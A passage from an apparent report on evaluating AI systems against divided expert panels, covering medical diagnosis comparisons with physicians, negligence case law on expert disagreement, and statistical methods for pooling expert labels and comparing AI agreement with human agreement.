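On the emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, compared the AI with 21 physicians in the United States and Britain. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, and their median experience was 12 years. They questioned the same simulated case file as the AI and could take as long and order as many tests as they liked. To keep them from finding the published cases and their answers, the study barred them from using search engines, language models and other online medical sources. The doctors averaged 19.9 percent accuracy on the 56 newest cases, while the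 most accurate configuration of the AI reached 85.5 percent on all 304. Using different sets of cases probably did not inflate the AI's relative performance, since the AI systems tended to do better on the newest cases.

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the test denied doctors the textbooks and colleagues they rely on in practice, and that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions. The 2026 scores partly address the objection about textbooks. Doctors with references scored 14 points higher, which cut the AI's lead from 61 points to 47. If the two groups of doctors were otherwise similar, the lack of references explains less than a quarter of the original gap.

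The choice of generalists is harder to defend. The journal selects its cases for difficulty, and a primary care doctor who suspected a rare cancer would normally refer the patient, but in the test that doctor had to finish the diagnosis. A score of 36 percent is relevant to a remote clinic that has nobody to refer patients to, but it doesn't show how the AI compares with a hospital's specialists. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that no single doctor could be expected to master the full range of cases. The same gap appears in seven of the eight studies in the *Nature Medicine* table, where every doctor in the comparison group came from internal medicine, emergency medicine or primary care.

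### The best performers

The best performers make more sense as a target for developers than as a condition for using an AI system. Software is easy to copy, and a hospital that could put copies of one doctor on every shift would choose its best, so there is some reason to ask whether an AI is as good as that doctor. But hospitals can't copy doctors, and patients may do worse if they have to wait for an AI that matches the best one.

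The best experts are also hard to identify, because the top score in any group is partly luck. The best of the 21 doctors in Nori and colleagues' study scored 41 percent, about twice the average, on roughly 36 cases. If all 21 had been equally skilled, with a 20 percent chance of solving any case, the top scorer would typically still have scored about 33 percent. Evaluators can remove most of the effect of luck by choosing the best people on one set of cases and scoring them on another, much as forecasting researchers pick "superforecasters" by their record on earlier questions.

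### A committee

Many hospitals send hard cancer cases to a committee of surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists. In those cases, the committee would make the decision if an AI did not. Nori and colleagues ask whether evaluators should compare advanced AI with individual physicians or with "entire hospital-like teams of generalists and specialists", but neither version of Microsoft's research tested such a team.

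A rough calculation shows why it might matter. Suppose that four generalists with references each solve 36 percent of the difficult cases, and that their successes are independent. The chance that at least one of them finds the diagnosis is

1 − (1 − 0.36)⁴ = 0.83

This figure equals the AI's score. It is optimistic for the four doctors, because generalists will often get the same cases wrong, and the group would also have to recognise which member was right. Specialists would have to be tested to find out whether they do much better.

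MAI-DxO imitates a committee. One language model plays five roles, including a doctor who challenges the leading diagnosis and another who objects to wasteful tests. This panel added little accuracy, so comparing MAI-DxO with a doctor working alone is less unfair than it may seem. In the 2025 research, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6 percent by itself and 81.9 percent with the panel, although the panel cut the cost of tests by about 40 percent.

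Committees are slow and expensive, and a confident senior member can sway the rest. A hospital might therefore accept an AI that is slightly worse than a committee but available in minutes. The hospital would still need to know how much worse the AI is, so cost alone is not a reason to leave the committee out of the comparison.

### Human tiers on one scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place several of these groups on a single scale. It extended "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks", a method from researchers at Epoch AI, a research organisation, and Google DeepMind. The method estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time, so that it can compare models that never took the same tests. The expected score is an S-shaped function of the difference between the two:

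expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The Policy Lab entered groups of people as if they were extra models, using human scores from published studies:

| Group | Estimated capability | GPT-5, at 2.81 |
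|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Above |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Above |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Above |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Below |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Below |

GPT-5 was the strongest model in the database, and newer models have since passed it. Leading models crossed the skilled generalist tier in early 2024 and the domain expert tier, one point higher, in 2025. At a similar pace, models would close the 0.16-point gap between GPT-5 and the committee in a few months, so the best current models have probably passed the committee too. The Policy Lab projects that leading models will reach the top-performer tier around October 2027.

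The tiers rest on very little data, since most groups have only two to four scores. The committee has two, and neither comes from a single committee that discussed every question and gave a joint answer. One is the 35 percent of problems that teams of mathematicians and strong students collectively solved on FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. The other, 79.6 percent on a finance benchmark, measures how often experts agreed with each other, not how often they were right. The top performers are a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on a mathematics test, and a leading player on a geography test.

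People with similar qualifications can also get quite different scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, one group of experts who had or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field scored 81.2 percent, while a group of PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7 percent. Skilled people from other fields scored 21.9 percent, worse than guessing among the four options, because the test's creators picked questions that most such people had answered wrongly. This selection lowers the generalists' score but has little to do with their general ability.

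The order of the tiers isn't independent evidence either. The Policy Lab left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, most of them tests of common sense that are easy for people but were long hard for AI systems. With all 38 included, the average human scored above the domain experts, because average people had mostly taken the easy tests and experts the hard ones. The scale helps show that "human level" covers a wide range, but a difference as small as 0.16 between a model and a committee is weak evidence.

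### The people affected

Patients bear the consequences of a medical decision and know things about those consequences that a panel of doctors does not, such as how hard a night away from home would be for them. Most patients can't read a scan, but many decisions include a part that needs no medical training. Suppose doctors agree that observation carries a 2 percent risk of missing a heart attack and admission a 1 percent risk. The patient should judge whether the lower risk is worth a night in hospital, and a cardiologist has no special expertise in that judgment.

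Evaluators can have specialists check the AI's risk estimates and ask patients whether the AI respected what mattered to them. This works less well when the decision also affects other people, for example when the patient would take the last free bed. Evaluators may then need public input on values.

### How courts treat a divided profession

Courts have dealt with disagreement among experts for much longer than AI evaluators have. When a patient sues a doctor for negligence, the court has to decide whether the doctor met the standard of care, the level of care the law requires. Often some experts testify that they would have done what the doctor did, and others testify that they would not have.

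The classic English case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which the hospital gave without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that "a responsible body of medical men" accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

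The judge compared the doctor with an ordinary skilled practitioner of the same specialty, and said that nobody needs the highest skill to avoid liability. This standard is a minimum rather than an average, since roughly half of all practitioners would be negligent if they had to meet the average. It depends more on the job than on the person doing it. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), the Court of Appeal refused to lower the standard for inexperienced doctors in a specialist baby unit. By that reasoning, a hospital could not defend using an AI on a specialist ward by showing that it is as good as a trainee.

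The responsible body can be very small. In *Defreitas v O'Brien* (1995), the Court of Appeal accepted that about eleven specialists could be enough, although the country had more than a thousand spinal surgeons. American courts that follow the "two schools of thought" rule may require more supporters. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), Pennsylvania's highest court protected doctors who follow a course advocated by a "considerable number" of respected professionals in the field. The three specialists in ten who would observe the patient probably satisfy both rules. A treatment that only eleven surgeons in a thousand support might satisfy the English rule but fail Pennsylvania's.

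In England, a court can find a doctor negligent even when other experts support the doctor's decision. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) concerned a two-year-old boy who suffered brain damage after his breathing failed. A doctor did not come when a nurse called, and later said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come. Experts disagreed about whether withholding the tube would have been acceptable. The House of Lords held that a court may reject a professional opinion that has no logical basis, for example because its supporters never weighed the risks against the benefits, but it expected this to be rare. It accepted the opinion of the doctor's experts in this case because the procedure has its own risks for a small child.

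The Supreme Court of Washington State went further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling lost much of her sight to glaucoma, which her ophthalmologists did not test for until she was 32. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court still held the doctors liable, reasoning that the test was cheap and harmless and that the whole profession's practice was not careful enough.

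Few courts elsewhere followed the decision, and its arithmetic is questionable. If the test wrongly flags one healthy person in twenty, it produces about 1,250 false alarms for every real case, and each false alarm leads to further tests and worry. The court looked closely at the price of the test but not at the effects of false alarms. Its more general point still holds, because a profession can agree on a practice without having good reasons for it.

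Courts give patients a larger role in deciding what doctors should tell them. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician did not warn a woman with diabetes of a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. Evidence that other obstetricians also did not give this warning was no defence.

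In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court held that doctors decide which alternative treatments are reasonable, using professional judgment under the *Bolam* approach. If ten treatments are possible and a doctor considers four reasonable, with the support of a responsible body of medical opinion, the doctor must discuss those four but need not mention the other six. The patient then chooses among the four.

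### What carries over to AI

*Bolam* supports a reference standard that accepts any answer responsible experts would back. The AI that recommended observation passed under a standard like this. *Bolitho* adds a check, in which evaluators ask experts whether any sensible weighing of risks and benefits leads to the AI's answer. Evaluators can do this without trusting the AI's own explanation.

A negligence case settles a narrower question than the one most evaluators face. The court decides whether a doctor must pay for one past injury, not whether the doctor's choice was as good as the alternatives. Courts also have reasons for leniency that don't apply to software, such as the unfairness of blaming a person for choosing one side of an honest dispute. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system can choose a better one instead.

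Judging each decision separately also leaves a loophole. Suppose that for each of 100 kinds of patient, one specialist in ten would send the patient home for defensible reasons. The specialists differ from one kind to the next, so each would discharge only 10 of the 100. If an AI discharges all 100, each decision has the support of some responsible specialists, but no specialist would make all of them. A developer under pressure to cut costs could arrive at such a system without breaking the *Bolam* rule. To catch it, evaluators have to compare the AI's overall discharge rate with the rates of individual doctors.

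When one system makes the same choice for everyone, a mistake can do more harm and be harder to discover. Suppose doctors are evenly split between two treatments and nobody knows which is better, but the worse one causes one extra death per 1,000 patients. Among a million patients, the divided profession causes 500 extra deaths. An AI that gives everyone the same treatment causes either none or 1,000, with equal probability. The expected number is 500 in both cases, so the tolerance that courts show to individual doctors is not obviously too generous on average, but the AI's worst outcome is twice as bad. Researchers can also compare the two treatments while doctors are divided, which they can't do if every patient receives the same one.

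One argument for the AI is that its errors are easier to correct. Once someone shows that a treatment is worse, the developer can change the system for every patient at once, whereas a thousand doctors may take years to change their habits. This is a good argument as long as someone is looking for the errors. When experts disagree about which treatment is better, a hospital could require the system to assign consenting patients to the options at random until the results show which is better.

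Scale also strengthens the case for the kind of scrutiny the court attempted in *Helling*. An ophthalmologist who sees 1,000 patients under 40 each year would see a case of the disease about once in 25 years, and might reasonably never reconsider not testing. An AI that advises ten million such patients and follows the same practice would miss about 400 cases. Testing them all would find most of those cases and, at the error rate assumed above, raise about 500,000 false alarms. The ratio of benefit to harm is the same for the doctor and the AI, but the AI's developer is deciding for ten million people and can fairly be expected to do the calculation instead of copying the profession.

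Letting patients choose may reduce uniformity. If the AI tells patients in the ten-specialist case that admission and observation are both reasonable, and explains the risks of each, different patients will choose differently. The evaluator would then need to score whether the AI presented the right options fairly, as well as which one it recommended. An AI that always lists the same option first, or describes the other in more frightening terms, could still steer almost everyone to the same treatment.

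## Turning a divided panel into one answer

An evaluator usually needs one answer per case to score the AI against. There are several ways to combine a divided panel's answers into one pooled label. They can give different results on the same votes, and some make sense only if each case has a correct answer.

### Majority vote, mean and median

Majority vote picks the answer that more than half of the panel gave or, with three or more options, often the most common one. One argument for it is fairness. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, majority vote is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. This argument applies whether or not there is a correct answer, so it supports voting on a restaurant as well as on a diagnosis. The other argument is that majorities are often right, which assumes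 that a correct answer exists.

If the experts give numbers, the evaluator can take the mean or the median. Suppose five doctors estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack at 1, 2, 2, 3 and 22 percent. The mean is 6 percent and the median is 2 percent, so a hospital that admits patients above 5 percent would admit this one only if it used the mean. The mean works well if the doctors' errors scatter evenly around the true risk, because high and low errors then cancel out. The median is safer if somebody may have misplaced a decimal point. But perhaps the fifth doctor noticed a warning sign that the other four missed, and the hospital can't tell which happened from the numbers alone. Forecasters face the same choice, though they can learn from later events which average did better.

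An evaluator can calculate either average even when no true value exists, but the result is then only a compromise. The median also works for ordered options, but it can be an option that most of the experts did not choose. If two of five doctors would discharge a patient, one would observe and two would admit, the median is observation, which only one of them chose.

### When a majority is more accurate than its members

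The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 why a majority can be more accurate than the people in it. Suppose three doctors answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 70 percent chance of being right. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

A panel of five does better still. But if each doctor is right less than half the time, adding doctors makes the majority worse:

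| Each doctor is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

As the panel grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100 percent in the first row and zero in the second. Even skilled professionals can be in the second row for some cases, such as a rare disease that looks like a common one.

The theorem requires the experts to be right or wrong independently of each other, and they seldom are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot doesn't solve this, because people who never speak to each other may still rely on the same evidence, concepts and methods. If one of them is wrong, what they share is more likely to be misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

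Suppose that four patient files in five are straightforward, and each doctor gets 80 percent of those right. The fifth contains a symptom that the doctors' common textbook explains badly, and each doctor gets only 30 percent of such files right. Each doctor is then right 70 percent of the time overall. A majority of three is right 76 percent of the time, and a majority of five 78.6 percent. If each doctor instead had an independent 70 percent chance of being right on every file, those figures would be 78.4 and 83.7 percent. Larger panels of doctors who share the textbook level off at about 80 percent instead of approaching 100, because the majority of a very large panel gets nearly all of the straightforward files right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong. Adding doctors who learned from a different textbook would help more than adding doctors who learned from the same one.

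Adding less skilled members can also make a panel's majority vote less accurate, even if those members are right more often than not. If three independent doctors are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. Adding two more who are each right 60 percent of the time lowers that to 86.9 percent.

Condorcet's argument also needs a correct answer that exists before anyone votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is controversial whether moral questions have such an answer, although a standard that a society has already settled on would be enough. A panel of psychiatrists could be right or wrong about whether an existing professional code requires chatbots to say they are AI. If no such code exists and the panel is deciding what the rule should be, its vote shows what most members prefer, and the theorem gives no reason to think a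 larger panel would choose better.

### How often a small panel sides with the minority

An evaluator may simply want to know what most of a profession would do, whether or not most of the profession is right. Small panels are poor at this when the profession is closely divided. If specialists split 55 to 45 and three of them serve on a randomly chosen panel, the chance that at least two hold the minority view is

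3 × 0.45² × 0.55 + 0.45³ = 0.334 + 0.091 = 0.425

A three-person panel therefore sides with the minority of the profession about 43 percent of the time. Three is the median panel size in the medical studies that Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed. Against panels of that size, an AI that always gave the profession's majority answer would score only about 57 percent on such cases. A panel of nine still sides with the minority about 38 percent of the time, and reducing that to 5 percent would take about 270 specialists.

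Small panels are much more reliable when the profession leans strongly one way. If it splits 80 to 20, a panel of three sides with the minority about 10 percent of the time. An evaluator could start with three experts and add more only when they disagree, although this misses cases in which all three happen to share the minority view.

### Adjudication and the Delphi method

In adjudication, the experts discuss a disputed case until they agree, or a senior expert decides. Discussion can keep a correct minority from being outvoted. If only one of three doctors has noticed that the patient takes a drug that distorts the blood test, she would probably mention it in a discussion, and the others could take it into account. But the doctors would then be relying on the same information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three matching answers given separately. They may also have agreed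 because one of them is senior or stubborn.

Adjudication works best when evidence and argument can establish an answer. A senior expert can also end a dispute about values, but that doesn't show the chosen answer is correct. If the crucial fact is missing from the file, discussion won't supply it. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, distinguish "annotation uncertainty", which comes from experts' mistakes, biases and inexperience, from "inherent uncertainty", which comes from the limited information in the case. More experts, better training and better tools can reduce annotation uncertainty, but they generally can't remove inherent uncertainty, and neither can adjudication.

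The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is an attempt to let experts exchange reasons without the pressure of rank. It usually has four steps:

1. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons.
2. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
3. The experts answer again, and may change their minds.
4. The facilitator repeats the process until the answers stop moving or enough experts agree.

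Organisers use Delphi panels in the same way for forecasts, which events can prove wrong, and for treatment guidelines and policy priorities, which may have no single correct answer. The method's main weakness is that experts can see the middle of the group's answers and may move towards it to avoid standing out. Asking them to explain any change helps somewhat. An evaluator should also keep the first-round answers, since they are the only ones the experts gave independently.

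### The Dawid-Skene model

A majority vote counts a careless expert as much as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to weight experts by their reliability without knowing any of the right answers. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), their aim was to estimate patients' "true response" from recorded answers. The procedure, which *DAiSEE* (2016) used to label videos of people for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, is a loop:

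1. Guess the true answer to each case, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each expert's answers with those guesses to estimate the expert's error rates.
3. Recalculate the likely answer to each case, giving more weight to experts with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Each expert's error rates form a table called a confusion matrix, which shows how often the expert gives each answer when each possible answer is true. If a cautious doctor admits almost everyone, "admit" from that doctor counts for little and "discharge" counts for a lot. In step 3, the probability that answer *c* is the true one is proportional to

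P(c) × P(expert 1's answer | c) × P(expert 2's answer | c) × …

where P(c) is how common that answer is overall.

Suppose that half of all patients need admission. Doctor A is right 95 percent of the time and doctors B and C are each right 60 percent of the time, whichever answer is true. Nobody knows this. Compared with the majority vote, A appears to be right 83 percent of the time, and B and C 76 percent each. When A disagrees with both of the others, the odds that A is right are now

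(0.83 / 0.17) × (0.24 / 0.76)² = 0.49

or a probability of 33 percent. The majority still wins, but A's answer already has some weight, and this changes the error rates in the next round. By the fifth round A's lone answer has a probability of 52 percent. With enough cases it settles at 89 percent, which is the correct figure.

The model can identify the most reliable doctor from how often each pair agrees. A agrees with each of B and C on 59 percent of cases, while B and C agree on only 52 percent. If all three err independently and are right more often than not, A must be the most reliable.

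That conclusion fails if B and C trained together and share their mistakes. Suppose each is still right only 60 percent of the time, but they now agree on 90 percent of cases. The loop will estimate that B and C are right about 95 percent of the time and A about 60 percent, which is nearly the reverse of the truth. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) describes a similar problem, in which all but one of the annotators are inaccurate and the accurate one looks like an outlier. Evaluators can guard against this by including some cases with a known outcome or by recruiting experts from different schools.

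The model also needs a lot of data. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that the number of quantities to estimate grows with the number of experts times the square of the number of possible answers. For ten specialists who choose among admission, observation and discharge, the model has to estimate 60 separate error rates. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the model when the same raters judge the same items and seem to have their own systematic biases.

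It also describes an extension called GLAD, which allows some items to be harder than others:

P(rater is right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

In the model, every rater has a 50 percent chance of being right when an item's easiness is zero, so disagreement on very hard cases doesn't count as evidence of a bad rater.

Both models assume that each case has exactly one true answer, so they will produce a single answer even for cases that don't have one. *DAiSEE*'s labels for boredom, for example, are estimates of a state that outside observers may be unable to see. The assumption is even riskier for contested norms. If the model pooled the three psychiatrists' ratings of "boundaries", it would probably assign C a high error rate for having a stricter view of what a chatbot must disclose, because C usually differed from the other two.

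### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed another way for a well-informed minority to win. It needs no record of each expert's past answers, so it can work on a single question. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The winner is the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

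Suppose the three specialists who would observe the patient know about a new test that makes a heart attack very unlikely. They also know that most of their colleagues haven't heard of it, so they expect to be outvoted. The six who would admit the patient don't know about the test and expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The panel's average predictions might look like this:

| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Difference |
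|---|---|---|---|
| Admit | 86% | 60% | −26 points |
| Observe | 13% | 30% | +17 points |
| Discharge | 1% | 10% | +9 points |

Observation wins because people who know something unusual can often predict the common mistake too, while people who make the mistake don't expect the other answer. Asking the specialists how confident they are might not help, since the six could be as sure as the three.

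Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, art prices and dermatologists' diagnoses. MIT reports that it made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a simple majority vote and 24.2 percent fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. The gain is useful but not huge. If a majority vote is wrong 30 percent of the time, the method would be wrong about 24 percent of the time.

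Most existing sets of expert labels don't include predictions, so an evaluator has to plan for the method before collecting answers. The method is also unreliable with very small panels. In a panel of three, one vote changes an answer's share by 33 percentage points, which can easily exceed the gap between the answer's predicted and actual popularity.

Prelec and colleagues suggest that the method could apply to judgments of artistic merit and to legal disputes. That seems reasonable when some panelists know more than others. But if the panel disagrees only about values, an answer can be surprisingly popular just because people misjudge their colleagues' views. For example, doctors who privately favour gentler persuasion may each assume they are alone. Discovering this would be useful, but it wouldn't show that gentler persuasion is right.

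### Majorities that contradict each other

Experts often answer several connected questions about a case. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a court of three judges that must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
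|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most judges find a valid contract and most find a breach, yet most find the defendant not liable, so the majority answers are inconsistent even though each judge's answers are consistent. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. The defendant wins if the court votes on the outcome, but loses if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them. List and Pettit also give an example in which workers vote on three premises and the majority answers support a conclusion that every worker rejects.

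No consistent AI could get full marks if these three majority answers were the reference standard. An AI that reasoned correctly from the majority's view of the contract and the breach would be marked wrong on liability. The same problem can arise in medicine, for example if doctors vote on whether a patient's risk is high, whether the patient lacks help at home, and whether to admit a patient for whom both are true.

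Which procedure is more accurate depends on the facts. Suppose each judge independently has a 70 percent chance of being right about each premise. If the defendant is liable, voting on the premises gives the right verdict 61 percent of the time (0.784 × 0.784), compared with 49 percent for voting on the outcome. But if there was a valid contract and no breach, voting on the premises wrongly holds the defendant liable 17 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for voting on the outcome. A court that especially wants to avoid holding an innocent party liable might therefore prefer to vote on the outcome.

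List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't specific to majority vote. They considered any procedure that accepts every consistent set of individual opinions, treats all members equally, and decides each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. No such procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group answers. A group has to give something up:

- It can vote only on the premises and deduce the rest, if its members agree on which questions are the premises.
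- It can give one person the power to resolve contradictions, much as a senior doctor does in adjudication.
- It can require a large majority and leave some questions unanswered. With three connected questions, more than two-thirds of the members must agree, so a court of three would have to be unanimous and would decide nothing in the case above.

The contradiction also disappears if the judges' views line up along a single dimension, perhaps from strict to lenient, so that on every question those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. With an odd number of judges, the majority answers then match those of the middle judge, who is consistent. Discussion may help a group reach this kind of alignment even when its members still disagree.

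An evaluator's easiest precaution is to record the experts' answers on the premises as well as the outcome. If the two procedures give different labels, the case can stay in the test with both labels and a note on how each came about.

### Keeping the uncertainty in the score

A single pooled label doesn't show whether the panel was unanimous or split five to four. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), which discusses pathologists who classify bone marrow cells, points out that 94 percent accuracy against such labels does not mean an AI matches clinical reality 94 percent of the time. Some newer methods reflect the panel's uncertainty in the AI's score.

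Stutz and colleagues replace the single label with many possible sets of "plausibilities", each dividing 100 percent among the answers. For the ten specialists, one set might give 55 percent to admission, 35 to observation and 10 to discharge, and another might give 40, 45 and 15. A statistical model generates thousands of sets compatible with the votes. "Annotation certainty" is how often the same answer has the largest share across these sets.

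If every set of shares is equally likely before the vote, then after it admission has about an 81 percent chance of having the largest share, observation about 17 percent and discharge about 2 percent. An AI that recommends observation then scores about 0.17 on this case instead of 0. These figures depend on how much the evaluator trusts the specialists. If each vote counts as three, the figure for admission rises to about 96 percent. Stutz and colleagues treat this trust as a setting that evaluators should vary, because evaluators can rarely measure it.

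Stutz and colleagues applied the approach to photographs of skin conditions. Each dermatologist had ranked several possible diagnoses, and earlier research had combined the rankings into a single top diagnosis for each photograph. They found that a large part of the data set was significantly uncertain and that the earlier scoring severely overestimated the AI's performance. Changing the assumed reliability of the dermatologists moved scores by several percentage points, enough to affect which AI model looked best. For some photographs, even the condition's risk category was unclear. Their statistical model assumes that the dermatologists' errors are independent, so it would still understate the uncertainty if they shared a mistake.

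*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) focuses on rankings of AI systems. If one vote decides the majority on an item, leaving out that rater can change the label and swap the ranks of two systems with similar scores. STABLEVAL estimates each rater's error rates as Dawid-Skene does, but it keeps the final probabilities instead of choosing the most likely answer. A response with an 89 percent chance of being correct therefore gets 0.89 points.

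The method helped most on MT-Bench, a test in which people compare language models' responses. There were six models and 65 raters, and the raters were unanimous on only 16.6 percent of responses. Bonagiri and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets of the raters and measured how much each model's rank moved:

| Method | Average standard deviation of a model's rank |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.259 |
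| Dawid-Skene, one answer per item | 0.223 |
| STABLEVAL | 0.197 |

The improvement over majority vote is about 0.06 of a place in the ranking, and with all the raters included, the three methods ranked the models in the same order. The scores changed more. Vicuna-13B scored 0.478 by majority vote and 0.622 with STABLEVAL, so it would meet an acceptance rule of "at least 0.5" only with STABLEVAL.

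On two data sets where raters mostly agreed, all three methods gave perfectly stable rankings. On a small medical data set with two raters and 39 responses, STABLEVAL was less stable than majority vote (0.587 against 0.503), probably because there was too little data to estimate the raters' reliability. In simulations with known answers, Dawid-Skene's scores were consistently closer to the truth than STABLEVAL's. In the paper's own results, STABLEVAL had higher error than majority vote with three labels per item, a common number in practice, although the paper says STABLEVAL's error was consistently lower. Stability is also a limited goal, since raters who all share a bias can produce a perfectly stable ranking.

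Olayinka's pathology model predicts a future reader's answer instead of using a pooled label. It estimates how much the five readers differ, both in how readily they mark a nucleus in general and in how they respond to particular places on a slide. It then simulates new readers who vary by the same amount and calculates how often they would agree with the AI.

This variation among readers makes the predictions less extreme. Suppose a typical reader has an 88 percent chance of marking a certain place. If readers differ widely, with a standard deviation of 2 on the model's log-odds scale, a randomly chosen reader has a little under an 80 percent chance of marking it. Treating the typical reader's answer as the truth would hide that difference.

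The approach doesn't require a true answer, so it could also apply to questions of professional judgment that have none. Its estimates still depend on the models' assumptions, so Olayinka tested the models on 800 simulated data sets that departed from those assumptions in eight ways. In seven, the models estimated the difference in agreement between reading with and without an algorithm's suggestions more accurately than the level of agreement in either condition. In the eighth, the link between the AI and the readers changed between conditions, and the 95 percent intervals from both main models missed the true difference every time.

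## Testing whether an AI differs from experts more than they differ from each other

A group's answer is usually easier to match than one person's, so how often an AI agrees with a pooled label isn't comparable to how often individual people agree with each other. Many evaluators use the second figure to judge whether the first is good, which can make an AI seem to have outperformed the people even if it hasn't.

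Three comparisons are possible in the ten-specialist case, for an AI that always says "admit":

| Comparison | Specialists | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with each other, AI with the majority | 40% | 100% |
| Each specialist with the majority of the other nine, AI with the majority | 60% | 100% |
| Specialists with each other, AI with a random specialist | 40% | 60% |

The second row corrects the mistake in the first by using a matched human baseline, which is the score of one person held out of the panel and compared with the pooled answer of the rest. Whichever specialist is held out, "admit" is still the most common answer among the other nine, so six specialists match it and four do not.

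The AI is still 40 points ahead in the second row, but this doesn't show that it is better than the specialists. It gets 100 percent by giving the most common answer, and so does each of the six specialists who would admit the patient. If observation is the right decision, all seven are wrong. The AI could also have said "admit" without reading the file. Alpha corrects for chance, so it would detect an AI that gives every file the same answer, as long as the majority answer varies, but not one that reads each file and predicts what most doctors would say.

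The unfair comparison can make an AI look better than people even when it has exactly the same skill. Suppose that three doctors and an AI each have an independent 80 percent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question. Two doctors agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

The majority of the three doctors is right 89.6 percent of the time, so the AI agrees with it more often:

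0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 0.738

The AI appears to be 6 points ahead. With a panel of nine, its apparent lead grows to 11 points, because the majority of a larger panel is more reliable.

Published results can lead readers to make the same mistake. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems rate scientific figures, an AI agent came within one point of the average human rating 93.4 percent of the time, while pairs of people came within one point of each other 71.5 percent of the time. *SciFigQual-Bench* warns that these are different quantities and that the AI's score doesn't show superhuman skill at checking captions.

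### Raw, matched and pairwise gaps

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, define three gaps between people and an AI, each measured with Krippendorff's alpha:

raw gap = α(people with each other) − α(AI with the pooled label)

matched gap = α(held-out people with the pooled label of the rest) − α(AI with the pooled label)

pairwise gap = average α(two people) − average α(AI and one person)

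A positive gap means people do better than the AI. The pooled label is the median rating. For the matched gap, the researchers hold out each rater in turn and calculate a single alpha from all the resulting pairs of scores, so one unusual rater can't determine the baseline. For the pairwise gap, they treat the AI as an extra member of the panel, so they don't need a pooled label.

He and colleagues applied these measures to three existing sets of software ratings. For each set, they used the scores of a leading AI system from the original research:

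| What people and the AI rated | Items | Ratings per item | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of computer code | 1,163 | 3 | GPT-4-turbo |
| Commit messages, in which programmers explain a change to code | 400 | 6 | GPT-4 |
| How readable a piece of code is | 124 | 9 | Mistral Large |

Raters scored the summaries on content, conciseness and fluency, and the commit messages on how well they explained what had changed and why. Some of the results were:

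| Ratings | People with each other | Matched human baseline | AI with the pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of summaries (Java code) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages: why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

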